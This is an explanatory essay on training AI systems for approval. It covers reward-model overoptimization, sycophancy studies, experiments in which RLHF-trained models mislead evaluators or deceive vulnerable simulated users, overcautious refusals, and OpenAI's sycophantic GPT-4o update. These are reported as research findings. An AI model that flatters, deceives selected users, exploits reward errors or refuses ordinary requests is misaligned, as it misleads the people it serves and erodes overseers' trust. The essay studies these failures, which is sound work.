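In all of these experiments, the trainer stays until the end. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) examined what happens to a learner when the approval stops. The learner moves around a grid of 25 squares with three obstacles and one green square, all in random positions. A simulated caregiver gives it 0.4 points for reaching the green square. The learner loses 0.045 points for each move forward and none for turning on the spot. After 6,000 episodes of 20 steps, the caregiver leaves.

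A plain reinforcement learner that had become good at the task soon stopped reaching the green square at all. With the caregiver present, a five-move trip incurs a penalty of 0.225 and earns a reward of 0.4, for a net gain of 0.175. Without the caregiver, the same trip brings only the penalty, so staying put is better. The learner is like the daughter who shares only for her father's praise, with the added detail that she gives something up by sharing. The penalty matters because without it, an unrewarded trip to the green square would be no worse than standing still.

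The second learner had what Rong and Kleiman-Weiner call an internal social reward model. This is a neural network that watches the caregiver's rewards during the first phase and learns to predict them from the learner's situation and action. The learner tries to maximize

$$U = R_e + P\,R_s + (1-P)\,R_i$$

where *R_e* is the reward from the environment (here only the cost of moving), *R_s* the caregiver's reward and *R_i* the internal model's prediction. *P* is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. When the caregiver left, this learner continued to reach the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

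The learner with an internal model could also learn new things without the caregiver. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained some learners with one obstacle and then put them in grids with five. Learners that practised there using only their internal model did better than learners whose training had stopped, and about as well as learners with a real caregiver. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the learner only when a second player reached the square, which required the learner to move a boulder out of that player's way. After the caregiver had gone, the learner with the internal model kept helping, while the one without it stopped.

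This persistence is better evidence of internalization than a chatbot's consistent good behavior after training has ended, because this learner was still learning and could have stopped. But the formula builds the persistence in by replacing the caregiver's reward with the predicted one when the caregiver leaves, so the learner never finds out that the real reward has stopped. The experiment therefore shows that such a mechanism would be sufficient, but not whether children have it. The caregiver also watched every episode of the first phase. A learner that had spent some of that phase unwatched and without reward might have learned to tell the difference, as Byrnes expects of the robot with the hidden reward button.

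Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then trained the internal model on a twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, the learner's internal reward rose while the number of green squares it reached fell. The badly trained model predicted reward for certain moves that led nowhere, and the learner repeated them in a loop. No teacher had created this positive reward cycle, which was a very small case of overoptimization.

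Each doubling of the number of rewards cut the internal model's error roughly tenfold. This is far more encouraging than the diminishing returns in the formal models of preference data. The likely reason is that this caregiver was so easy to predict, since it always gave a reward of 0.4 for one visible event.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare the people who rate chatbots' answers to caregivers, and the reward model to the learner's internal model of the caregivers' approval. The comparison fits well for the phase after the caregiver leaves, when a policy trains against a fixed predictor of somebody's approval and nobody is there to correct it. The two arrangements otherwise differ.

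| | Simulated caregiver | Standard RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | One caregiver, perfectly consistent | Many raters, who often disagree |
| What the predictor learns from | A reward for each step | Choices between whole answers |
| Does direct approval train the policy? | Yes, for the whole first phase | No, only the predicted score does |
| Limit on drifting from earlier behaviour | No explicit penalty | KL penalty |
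| After training on the predictor | The learner still carries it | The chatbot runs without it |

The last row matters most for whether a model trained with RLHF internalizes anything. A person who has adopted a parent's standards can use them to adjust their behaviour in situations the parent never saw. A finished chatbot has only the habits it learned from the reward model. It resembles the learners whose training had stopped, which did worse on the harder grids than those that could still consult an internal model.

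If a developer later trains the chatbot on something else, it becomes more like the plain learner. Courtesy that takes a few extra words could fade if the new training rewards short answers, as the trips to the green square did when the learner lost 0.045 points for moving. The closest equivalent to letting the learner keep its internal model is to keep a preference reward model running alongside the new rewards, as DeepSeek did in the last stage of training R1. The reward model's mistakes then also affect the new training.

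### Learners that punish one another

A caregiver who had stayed would have seen the learner going in circles. Peers might also notice such behavior, and several research groups have built simulated societies in which learners can punish one another.

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studied learners that forage for berries, some of which are poisonous. The poison takes effect after a delay, so a learner that has eaten 20 berries by then can't easily tell which one harmed it. Learners became better at avoiding the poisonous berries when eating them was taboo and other learners punished it. This supports the argument that disapproval can teach faster than physical consequences do, at least when the taboo is on berries that are actually poisonous.

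Köster and colleagues then added a second taboo, against a harmless berry. The learners now had less to eat and could be punished for more offences, yet the group did better overall. The extra rule gave them more practice at enforcing and obeying rules, which made them better at following the taboo against the harmful berry.

The extra taboo could have this effect because there was also a useful taboo and because learners lost little by obeying the extra one. A rule against eating the most nourishing berry would also provide practice, but learners might lose far more from it than they gained from the practice. The experiment shows that learners can pick up and enforce a rule regardless of its merits, but not which rules they would develop on their own, because the researchers introduced the taboos.

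Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) came closer to that question in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Their learners learned separately, except that each could see every punishment in the group. Each had a classifier that sorted behaviour into approved and disapproved, and a built-in motivation to punish what the group punished. Norms emerged in groups of these learners, and the researchers investigated when those norms benefited the group.

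The classifier resembles a reward model because it predicts other agents' approval. In RLHF, however, raters decide what to reward without input from the policy, whereas each of these learners both learns the norm and helps enforce it. If the group's disapproval shifts, so does the evidence from which everyone learns. Because the punishments are public, a learner can also find out what the group objects to without committing the offence, as people do through gossip. Public punishment alone doesn't create reputations, which would also require the learners to remember what each agent had done and treat it accordingly.

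A motivation to punish with the group can lead learners to agree on which acts to punish, but that agreement doesn't depend on whether the acts are harmful. Suppose each of ten learners punishes an act if most of the group did so in the previous round, and otherwise doesn't. If six happen to punish it in the first round, all ten will punish it in every later round. If only four do, the norm dies out.

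Once such a norm exists, it can be very hard to abandon. Suppose each learner loses 1 point per round by obeying the rule, and each of the nine others takes half a point from anyone who breaks it. A learner that breaks the rule saves 1 point but loses 4.5. Every learner would be better off if the rule disappeared, but none gains by being the first to ignore it. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* similarly notes that punishment or internalization can sustain human norms that aren't good for society, such as norms about gender roles.

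Peers can stop a learner from exploiting an error in its own reward if they can see what it is doing, recognize it as a fault and lose nothing by objecting. If every member of the group has the same faulty reward model, the last two conditions do not reliably hold, because the pacing would look right to all of them. One learner's error could then spread and become a permanent custom, and the group would punish a learner that walked straight into the house instead of pacing.

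A human group has some protection against this because its members were raised by different people and have different ideas of what is right. Copies of one chatbot lack that protection because they all had the same training. Developers who want chatbots to check one another would probably get more from models with different training, for the same reason that four approvers with separate weaknesses are better than four who all like praise.

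### From grids to language models

A grid is useful because the right answer is known. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner could count visits to the green square and see them fall while the internal reward rose. Researchers can't directly count how often a chatbot gives good advice, so experiments with language models have to rely on a second, better-informed judge, which may have its own faults.

These experiments gain that clarity by using learners that start out knowing nothing. The plain learner knew only that the green square had once brought a reward. A language model starts RLHF after training on many descriptions of praise, duty and cheating, and it might treat approval as a comment because the people in its training data do. A learner's failure to reach the house on a grid therefore doesn't mean that a language model would fail at a similar task, but it is a reason to check, particularly in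 long tasks with a separate reward for every step.

Making a learner more capable probably won't, by itself, stop it from exploiting its teacher's rewards. In Ho and colleagues' experiments, the better an algorithm was at maximizing reward, the worse people did at training it, and participants mostly failed to adapt. The comparison covers only four small algorithms, but the reason applies more generally, because a learner that plans further ahead will find more of the loops that its teacher overlooked, where it can collect reward repeatedly. Experiments with a cartoon dog can't show whether a more capable language model also becomes better at working out what the teacher meant, or whether its training gives it any reason to act on that.

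The simulated societies are even harder to scale up, because language models already know most human norms, and a group of them that enforces a rule may be repeating what it has read. Researchers could avoid this by inventing a useful custom, a pointless one and a harmful one, and giving them to different groups. Only some groups would be able to criticize members who broke the custom. The researchers would then replace the original members one at a time with models that had never seen the custom. If the harmful custom outlasted the original members only in the groups that could criticize, criticism would be the reason it survived.

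## Experiments on language models trained for approval

Experiments on language models trained for approval usually use a larger reward model, an answer key or a person with more time as the second, better-informed judge of the results.

The choice of second judge determines which faults an experiment can detect. Having the original raters judge new answers shows where a reward model has mispredicted their ratings, but detecting a falsehood that the raters believe requires a judge who knows the truth.

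### A reward model that stays fixed

Measuring overoptimization with human raters is expensive, because small changes in quality only show up over many ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* simulated the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This "gold" model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models to predict its choices. They then froze each proxy, optimized a language model's answers against it, and scored the results with the gold model.

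The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score followed

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *R* is the gain in gold score, *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β depend on the proxy. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. Choosing the best of about 1,400 answers gives *d* = 2.5 and a gain of 1.25, which is the peak. Choosing the best of 60,000 gives *d* = 3.2 and a gain of 1.16, so the extra searching makes the chosen answer slightly worse. With reinforcement learning, log *d* replaces the *d* inside the brackets. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula for sampling after tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted a later test with 60,000.

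Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the damage, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. A KL penalty stopped the policy earlier but did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger, more capable one did not exploit the proxy more. It gained less from optimization because it started out better, but both peaked at about the same distance. This differs from the experiments with virtual dogs, in which better planners found more of their teachers' loopholes. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers expect that their curves will no longer hold if models become able to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

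People can also keep working towards a standard without new feedback. A comedian who polishes an act alone for a year, guided only by a memory of what audiences liked, may end up with something nobody laughs at. A friend who watched a rehearsal would probably say so. In these experiments, the gold model's scores gave the researchers a similar warning, but the policy did not receive them.

Later work showed that training a policy directly on a fixed set of recorded choices, without a reward model, is enough to cause overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Correcting for answer length, which is one of the easier things for a policy to exploit, did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

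Aouad and colleagues tested their limit on useful optimization with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. A developer who uses that limit to set the KL divergence can raise it by only about 2.3 units with ten times as much data.

In all these experiments, "quality" means the gold model's score. If the gold model scores flattery highly, a policy that learns to flatter will appear to be improving. The curves therefore show how far a policy can drift from its approvers' preferences, but not whether those preferences are good.

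### Asking the raters again

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two answers at each turn. About once a week, the researchers trained a new reward model on the enlarged data and used it to train a new policy, which the crowdworkers then talked to.

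Crowdworkers preferred the refreshed models to those trained on a fixed data set. But the refreshed models also had more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from the original data. They trained a second on the same number, with a third from the original data, a third between answers preselected by an early reward model, and a third between answers from the refreshed policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the gain came from which answers people had compared rather than how many.

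New comparisons cover the unfamiliar answers the policy has begun to write, but they become harder to learn from. The final reward model correctly predicted 74% of raters' choices between answers in the original data, but only 67% between answers from updated policies.

Bai and colleagues also split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against only one of the models. The two models' scores agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, the model used to train the policy gave it noticeably higher scores than the other did. The second model had no more data than the first, but training it on different comparisons was enough to reveal the problem. This check would have missed a weakness common to all the raters, because both halves of the data would have contained it.

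*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* gives the best measurement of how much updating the reward model reduces overoptimization. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi trained a small policy over four rounds, with a larger reward model as the simulated rater. After the first round, policies that had moved very far from their starting point got scores below zero from the simulated rater. In later rounds, the scores of such policies stayed above zero. But improvement slowed after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every variant they tested.

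The most reliable variant kept all the old comparisons and restarted the policy each round from the original imitation-trained model. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy, badly overoptimized policies were hard to correct, even with a better reward model.

Updated RLHF works best in this experiment when each round discards the trained model and keeps only the record of what the raters preferred. People can't restart this way. A new manager who dislikes flattery may inherit an employee who has practiced it for ten years. Developers who continue training from an earlier policy are closer to the human case and take on more of its risks.

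The simulated rater in these experiments also applies the same preferences in every round, which is common outside the large laboratories. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note that researchers widely report much better results from repeatedly updated training than from training on a fixed data set. Open-source projects can rarely afford a continuous supply of human ratings, so Dong and colleagues scored the new answers with a preference model built from public data. This kind of updating corrects mistakes about unfamiliar answers, but because the preference model stays fixed, it doesn't reproduce a friend who grows tired of compliments. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers could have changed their minds, but the study did not measure whether they did.

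### Gains beyond the rated examples

Training for approval sometimes makes models more honest. Bai and colleagues tested their models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. RLHF raised the scores of large models, and the improvement grew with model size, even without new ratings. Bai and colleagues had told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful and asked for answers that were both helpful and honest, which probably contributed to the improvement. They saw plenty of room for further improvement and did not expect RLHF to be the best way to make models honest.

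Some of the benefit carried over to programming, which made up little of the feedback. RLHF made a large model that had already trained on code somewhat better at writing it, though putting a few good examples in the original model's prompt helped slightly more. Smaller models became worse at programming. A child who is praised for sharing toys may similarly go on to share sweets, but the large model may have improved because it followed instructions more closely in general.

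Earlier in the same project, many policies had overgeneralized, giving the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they advised users to seek professional help when they expressed the slightest displeasure. To collect data on harm, the researchers had asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and pick the more harmful of its two answers. The ratings therefore contained many examples of what to avoid but very few of skilful responses to dangerous requests, and a policy could easily score well by refusing.

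A new employee who was told only about their mistakes might become evasive too, but a colleague would notice within a day and could demonstrate a better reply. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the model's evasiveness by including more ordinary requests for help in the training, and proposed asking raters to pick the best answer instead of the worst.

### What raters reward

Agreeing with a user is an easier way to win approval than tact. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports sycophancy in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

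These models are now several generations old, and the more lasting contribution is the analysis of where the behavior came from. The researchers took 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and had GPT-4 label how the two answers differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, but they also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

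With a penalty weight of 0.1, even a 56% preference for agreement would lead the policy to give the agreeable one of two otherwise equal answers 92% of the time. But real answers differ in many ways at once, and the policy may favor a more accurate answer over a more agreeable one.

Optimizing against the reward model for Claude 2 had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the researchers sampled up to 32 answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the model's answers shifted less towards the user's stated beliefs, and it less often repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, it repeated such mistakes more often, and its feedback became more biased towards what the user liked. The model was somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or imitation had probably contributed.

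Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts stating 266 misconceptions and compared possible replies. The reward model preferred a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the persuasive reply, because the researchers had selected it from 4,096 attempts and the correction gave no reasons. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred it, though on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the persuasive reply 45% of the time.

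Similarly, crowdworkers mostly preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They were judging replies to somebody else's mistake, so they had no pride at stake, and they couldn't look anything up. Sycophantic answers could still fool them when they didn't know the subject, which suggests that people need knowledge as well as detachment to recognize such answers.

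People, including young children, also give in to the temptation to agree, but trained models seem to abandon answers they have good grounds for more readily than people do. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 versions of open models from five families, at stages from pretraining to release. The pretrained models rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, but every version with further training did. When the objection named an alternative, most of those further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. A person would presumably defend a fact they were sure of more stubbornly than a guess.

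That further training includes imitating sample answers as well as optimizing for preferences, so raters' choices may not be the only cause. Sample answers in which an assistant politely accepts correction could teach the same habit. Shapira and colleagues similarly note that other evaluations have found sycophancy in long conversations and in models that handle images but have not identified its cause.

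It is also unclear how many of these answers people would call sycophantic. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* and concluded that it does not evaluate human perception. "Sycophancy" traditionally implies insincerity for personal gain, and a changed quiz answer doesn't establish either. Users might see a needless apology as good manners. To find out whether a peer would have noticed the flattery, researchers would need to show people the conversations and ask them.

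### When evaluators can't check the answer

A sycophantic answer agrees with something the user already believes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training for approval also makes a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right. They used RLHF to train models on two tasks with known right answers, and had people judge answers each model gave before and after the training. One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice. The other was to write a program.

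The 35 people who judged the reading task had three minutes per question, though most people would need about 15 minutes to read the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. RLHF raised the approval rate for answers by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more likely to be right.

| Task, and what training rewarded | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after RLHF | All judgments that were mistaken, before and after RLHF |
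|---|---|---|
| Reading, predicted judgments of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the first row, people judging the trained model did worse than they would have by tossing a coin. They spent at least as much time on the trained models' answers as on answers from before the training, so they hadn't become careless. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the answer was correct. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

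For about two years this was the standard demonstration that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. Then *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), reported serious flaws found by examining the code. In the reading task, the software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward model received no passage at all, so it couldn't recognize the right answer.

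Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the version that rewarded predicted user preferences, but gave both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. The reward rose because the answers improved. In this experiment, training on a general measure of people's preferences made the model more truthful, even though the reward didn't use an answer key.

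Their replication also has limits. When they removed the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell while the reward rose, so the newer model or the added reasoning accounts for part of the difference. They didn't repeat the study with human judges or rerun the programming task. The software had cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, which weakens the original result but doesn't overturn it. The original researchers defended the limited information as realistic, since busy people often judge what they haven't had time to read.

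The results of both experiments can be correct for the conditions they tested. A student who hasn't read a novel has good reason to practise sounding convincing if the teacher hasn't read it either, but if both have read it, the easiest way to get a good mark is usually to give the right answer. People would probably respond to these two situations much as the models did. For RLHF, it matters how often raters are in the position of the teacher who hasn't read the novel, which becomes more likely as models take on work that few raters can check.

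A peer who knew the passage could easily have spotted a wrong answer in the reading task. Repetition was an even simpler clue. In their first attempts to reproduce the original result, Chandna and colleagues found that a trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. This pattern would be obvious to a peer who saw twenty answers in a row, but a reward model that scores each answer separately can't detect it.

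### When only a few users are easily misled

Developers can train a language model on reactions from the people who use it, as well as on judgments from raters, who didn't ask for the work they judge. Users' thumbs-up ratings cost nothing to collect and reflect what users want. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when some of those users are easy to mislead.

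The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already received safety training, and used other language models to simulate users and their ratings. The conversations covered personal problems, bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics. They repeatedly collected ratings and retrained the model on them. When every simulated user rewarded bad conduct, the model learned within a few rounds to mislead users or encourage harmful choices.

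More surprisingly, when only 2% of the users in the conversations about personal problems would reward such conduct, the model learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and treated them badly, while still behaving properly with the other 98%. The majority's preference for honest answers doesn't protect the vulnerable few. Suppose a misleading answer earns one point more than an honest one from an easily misled user and one point less from anybody else. Misleading everyone lowers the average score by 0.96, but a model that can tell the users apart can raise it by 0.02 by misleading only the vulnerable 2%.

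Rater anonymity is therefore a safeguard. Williams and colleagues point out that a model normally has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can only exploit weaknesses that are common among raters. In the example, a model that couldn't tell the users apart would do best by answering all of them honestly. The safeguard weakens if raters have long conversations with the model, as Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers did, because people reveal a lot about themselves when they talk.

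Fraudsters choose their victims in the same way, so a human learner paid for each thumbs-up might well do the same, though many would refuse out of conscience or fear of getting caught. Gossip is a weaker check than usual on this misconduct, because someone who asked a hundred users about the model would hear good reports from about 98 of them, and the two victims might give the warmest reports.

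Williams and colleagues tried two ways of adding the missing check. Mixing in safety training, which made up as much as 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harm. They also had a second language model remove any conversations it considered harmful before training, which is similar to having an informed peer watch the learner. This often helped, but the second model was better at recognizing open misconduct than subtler misconduct, and in the booking conversations the trained model shifted from open misconduct to the subtler kind.

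Standard tests were even less useful for catching the behavior. On published tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the models often looked no worse than before training, and those that had received extra safety training sometimes looked better. These tests don't include the particular users who trigger the behavior, so a developer has to check the model on conversations like those it trained on, including the rare ones.

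The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them easy to mislead. The experiment therefore shows what training can do when some users are easy to mislead, but not how common such users are or how well a real company's filters would work. The effect also appeared in Google's open Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model.

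### Principles and consequences

Stating what the approver cares about might make bare ratings harder to exploit. Sharma and colleagues tested this with Claude 2's reward model. Before each conversation, they inserted a request for truthful answers and an acknowledgement from the assistant. The reward model then consistently picked less sycophantic answers, although its parameters and the ratings it was trained on stayed the same.

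Telling the judge to value truth reduced sycophancy somewhat, but far less than a perfect judge did, since an ordinary judge still has to know what is true. The researchers tested the perfect judge, which always preferred the truth, on a model they had told to flatter. On the hardest misconceptions, even the answer it picked as the best of 4,096 was sycophantic about 25% of the time, compared with about 75% for the ordinary reward model.

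The principle goes to the judge, and in training the policy would still receive only a score. A parent who explains a rule, by contrast, gives the reason to the child. In Parke's experiment, boys resisted forbidden toys better when they heard a reason. To compare the two arrangements, researchers could train one policy on scores from a judge with principles and another on the same scores plus the judge's written explanations, then test both on cases that the explanations cover but the scored examples don't.

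Another approach is to delay the rating. A customer who rates a shopping assistant at checkout is really rating a prediction about the purchase, which the assistant can inflate. *RLHS* (2025) proposes that evaluators rate the assistant after seeing a simulation of what happened next, such as whether the product did what the buyer needed. It compares ordinary immediate feedback with two versions of this "hindsight" feedback, one that reveals only some of the outcome and one that reveals all of it.

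Suppose a buyer expects a satisfaction of 5 after an honest description and gets 5, but expects 8 after an exaggerated one and gets 3. The exaggerated description scores 3 points higher if the buyer rates it immediately, but 2 points lower if the buyer rates it in hindsight. The builder in the formal models had a similar incentive to be honest, because the customer might later discover the unnecessary repair. Rating in hindsight includes that discovery in the score even if the two never meet again. However, if the simulation wrongly predicts that buyers will be happy, the policy can exploit the error.

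Feedback given in hindsight must also come late enough for users to have seen the harm. In one of Williams and colleagues' settings, simulated users acted on the model's advice before giving their later ratings. The researchers made harmful choices feel good at first, which they admit is unrealistic, and the model learned to encourage those choices. Someone who has just enjoyed a first cigarette is a poor judge of the advice to try one. A doctor or an old friend would object long before the harm appeared, because they already know how such choices tend to turn out.

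### What the models wrote in private

It is harder to establish whether any of these models would behave differently if nobody were scoring them. The closest evidence comes from a further test by Williams and colleagues, who gave a trained model space to reason before answering and told it that the user wouldn't see this reasoning. Training hadn't rewarded or punished anything the model wrote there.

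In its private reasoning, the model nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, even when that meant misreading the situation. If it had learned to pretend for its users, it might have stopped pretending there. It sometimes openly considered manipulating the user, supposedly for the user's benefit, and only rarely stated a harmful aim without that excuse. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, after the human habit of finding justifications for what one already wants to do. They speculate that the model had in some way internalized the excuses it gave to users.

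A person who reasoned like this in a diary would seem to have come to believe their own excuses. This conclusion is less certain for a language model, because its written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produces its answer. The model may just have continued the text with whatever best fitted the advice it was about to give.

A more direct test would be to tell the trained model that the rating button is broken and see whether it still gave vulnerable users bad advice. If it did, despite correctly interpreting the message to mean that no rating would follow, training would have left a habit that no longer depended on approval, though not one that moral education should instil.

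## Records of raters and released models

Many experiments on language models use a second model in place of the raters or users. In real projects, the raters are paid people who work to instructions and deadlines, and the public also judges a chatbot once a company releases it.

### The people who rate

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Applicants took a screening test, and OpenAI favored those who agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. The contractors worked from written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, about a fifth were Filipino, another fifth were Bangladeshi and a sixth were American. Three-quarters were under 35.

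The company knew who these raters were, but the policy had no information about their identities. The company also changed their instructions, telling them to put helpfulness to the user first when they compared answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models.

OpenAI picked its raters partly for agreeing with its researchers, but two raters chose the same answer only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Suppose each pair has one answer that most raters prefer, and every rater picks it with probability *p*. Two raters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.73 when *p* is about 0.84. On that assumption, about one choice in six records a minority view. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so there was usually no second choice to check the first against. Bai and colleagues at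 Anthropic didn't select crowdworkers for agreement, and later found that the crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

Some of this disagreement comes from differences between people, which are lost when a developer pools their choices. The PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, preserves them. For the dataset, 1,500 people from 75 countries held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models, scored the answers from 1 to 100 and filled in a survey about themselves. The ranking of the models depended partly on who was rating. A developer could likewise record who approved of what, although the standard reward model does not use that information.

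Companies now often buy ratings from specialist vendors. Nathan Lambert describes a contract worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Buyer and vendor first agree on long instructions that cover many corner cases. They spend the early weeks on calibration, and the buyer usually discards more of the early batches than the later ones because of quality problems. For mathematics or programming, vendors book qualified raters weeks ahead. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but training commonly uses only which answer they preferred, so "slightly better" and "far better" count the same.

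In multi-turn work, the person chatting with the model usually also rates it, because the conversation has to continue in real time. Lambert mentions a worry, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, that this arrangement encourages sycophancy. The experiments on ingratiation give this worry some support, since onlookers were harder to charm.

Raters' own accounts suggest that many have little time to be careful. In September 2025, Varsha Bansal reported in the *Guardian* on people who rate Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic. GlobalLogic's team of more specialized raters had grown from 25 people in 2023 to almost 2,000, many of them teachers and writers and some with doctorates. Pay started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for specialists. One rater said the time allowed for a task had shrunk from 30 minutes to 15, although a single answer to check could run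 to 500 words. Raters also said they had to work on subjects they didn't know, including cancer treatment. When two raters disagreed, they sometimes had to meet and settle on a score, and one rater said the more domineering person tended to win.

These are the recollections of workers willing to talk to a reporter, so they may overstate how bad conditions usually are. Still, they suggest that the three-minute limit in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment was harsher than ordinary working conditions, but not absurdly so.

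Raters can rarely find out what effect their judgments had. Google told the *Guardian* that the ratings were one of many aggregated data points for measuring how well its systems work, and did not directly affect its algorithms or models. Even when a buyer wants ratings for training, Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth probably never reach a final model. A parent who praises a child for sharing can watch what the child does next and adjust, but a rater who has rewarded a bad habit will usually never see it again, and the company's researchers have to make any correction.

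Outsiders can't check much of this for current models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes its crowd workers in one paragraph, which mentions preference selection, safety evaluation, adversarial testing and fair pay but doesn't give the number of workers, their hours or their rates of agreement. According to Lambert, no openly released model in 2026 comes with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Reward models have been just as hard to inspect. Lambert and colleagues complained in 2023 that developers seldom released or rigorously evaluated them, even though the finished chatbots they had shaped faced heavy scrutiny.

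### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI gave its account in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29) and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2).

OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, each with its own weight. These included whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and says that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers.

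A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' thumbs score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the thumbs make up a share *w* of the total reward, the honest answer leads by

$$(1-w)\times 1 - w\times 2 = 1-3w$$

With *w* at 20%, honesty leads by 0.4 points. With *w* at 40%, flattery leads by 0.2. If the two answers start out equally likely and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best policy gives the honest answer 98% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's posts don't give the real weights.)

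Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small share of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said its behavior felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the users' approval and launched the update.

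Of everyone involved in this process, the testers were most like colleagues who know someone's usual manner, and they sensed something that didn't show up in the approval data. But OpenAI wrote its account after the problem became public, when it is easy to read an uneasy remark as a warning. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. If they often do, launching was more reasonable than it looks.

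The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the flattery, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

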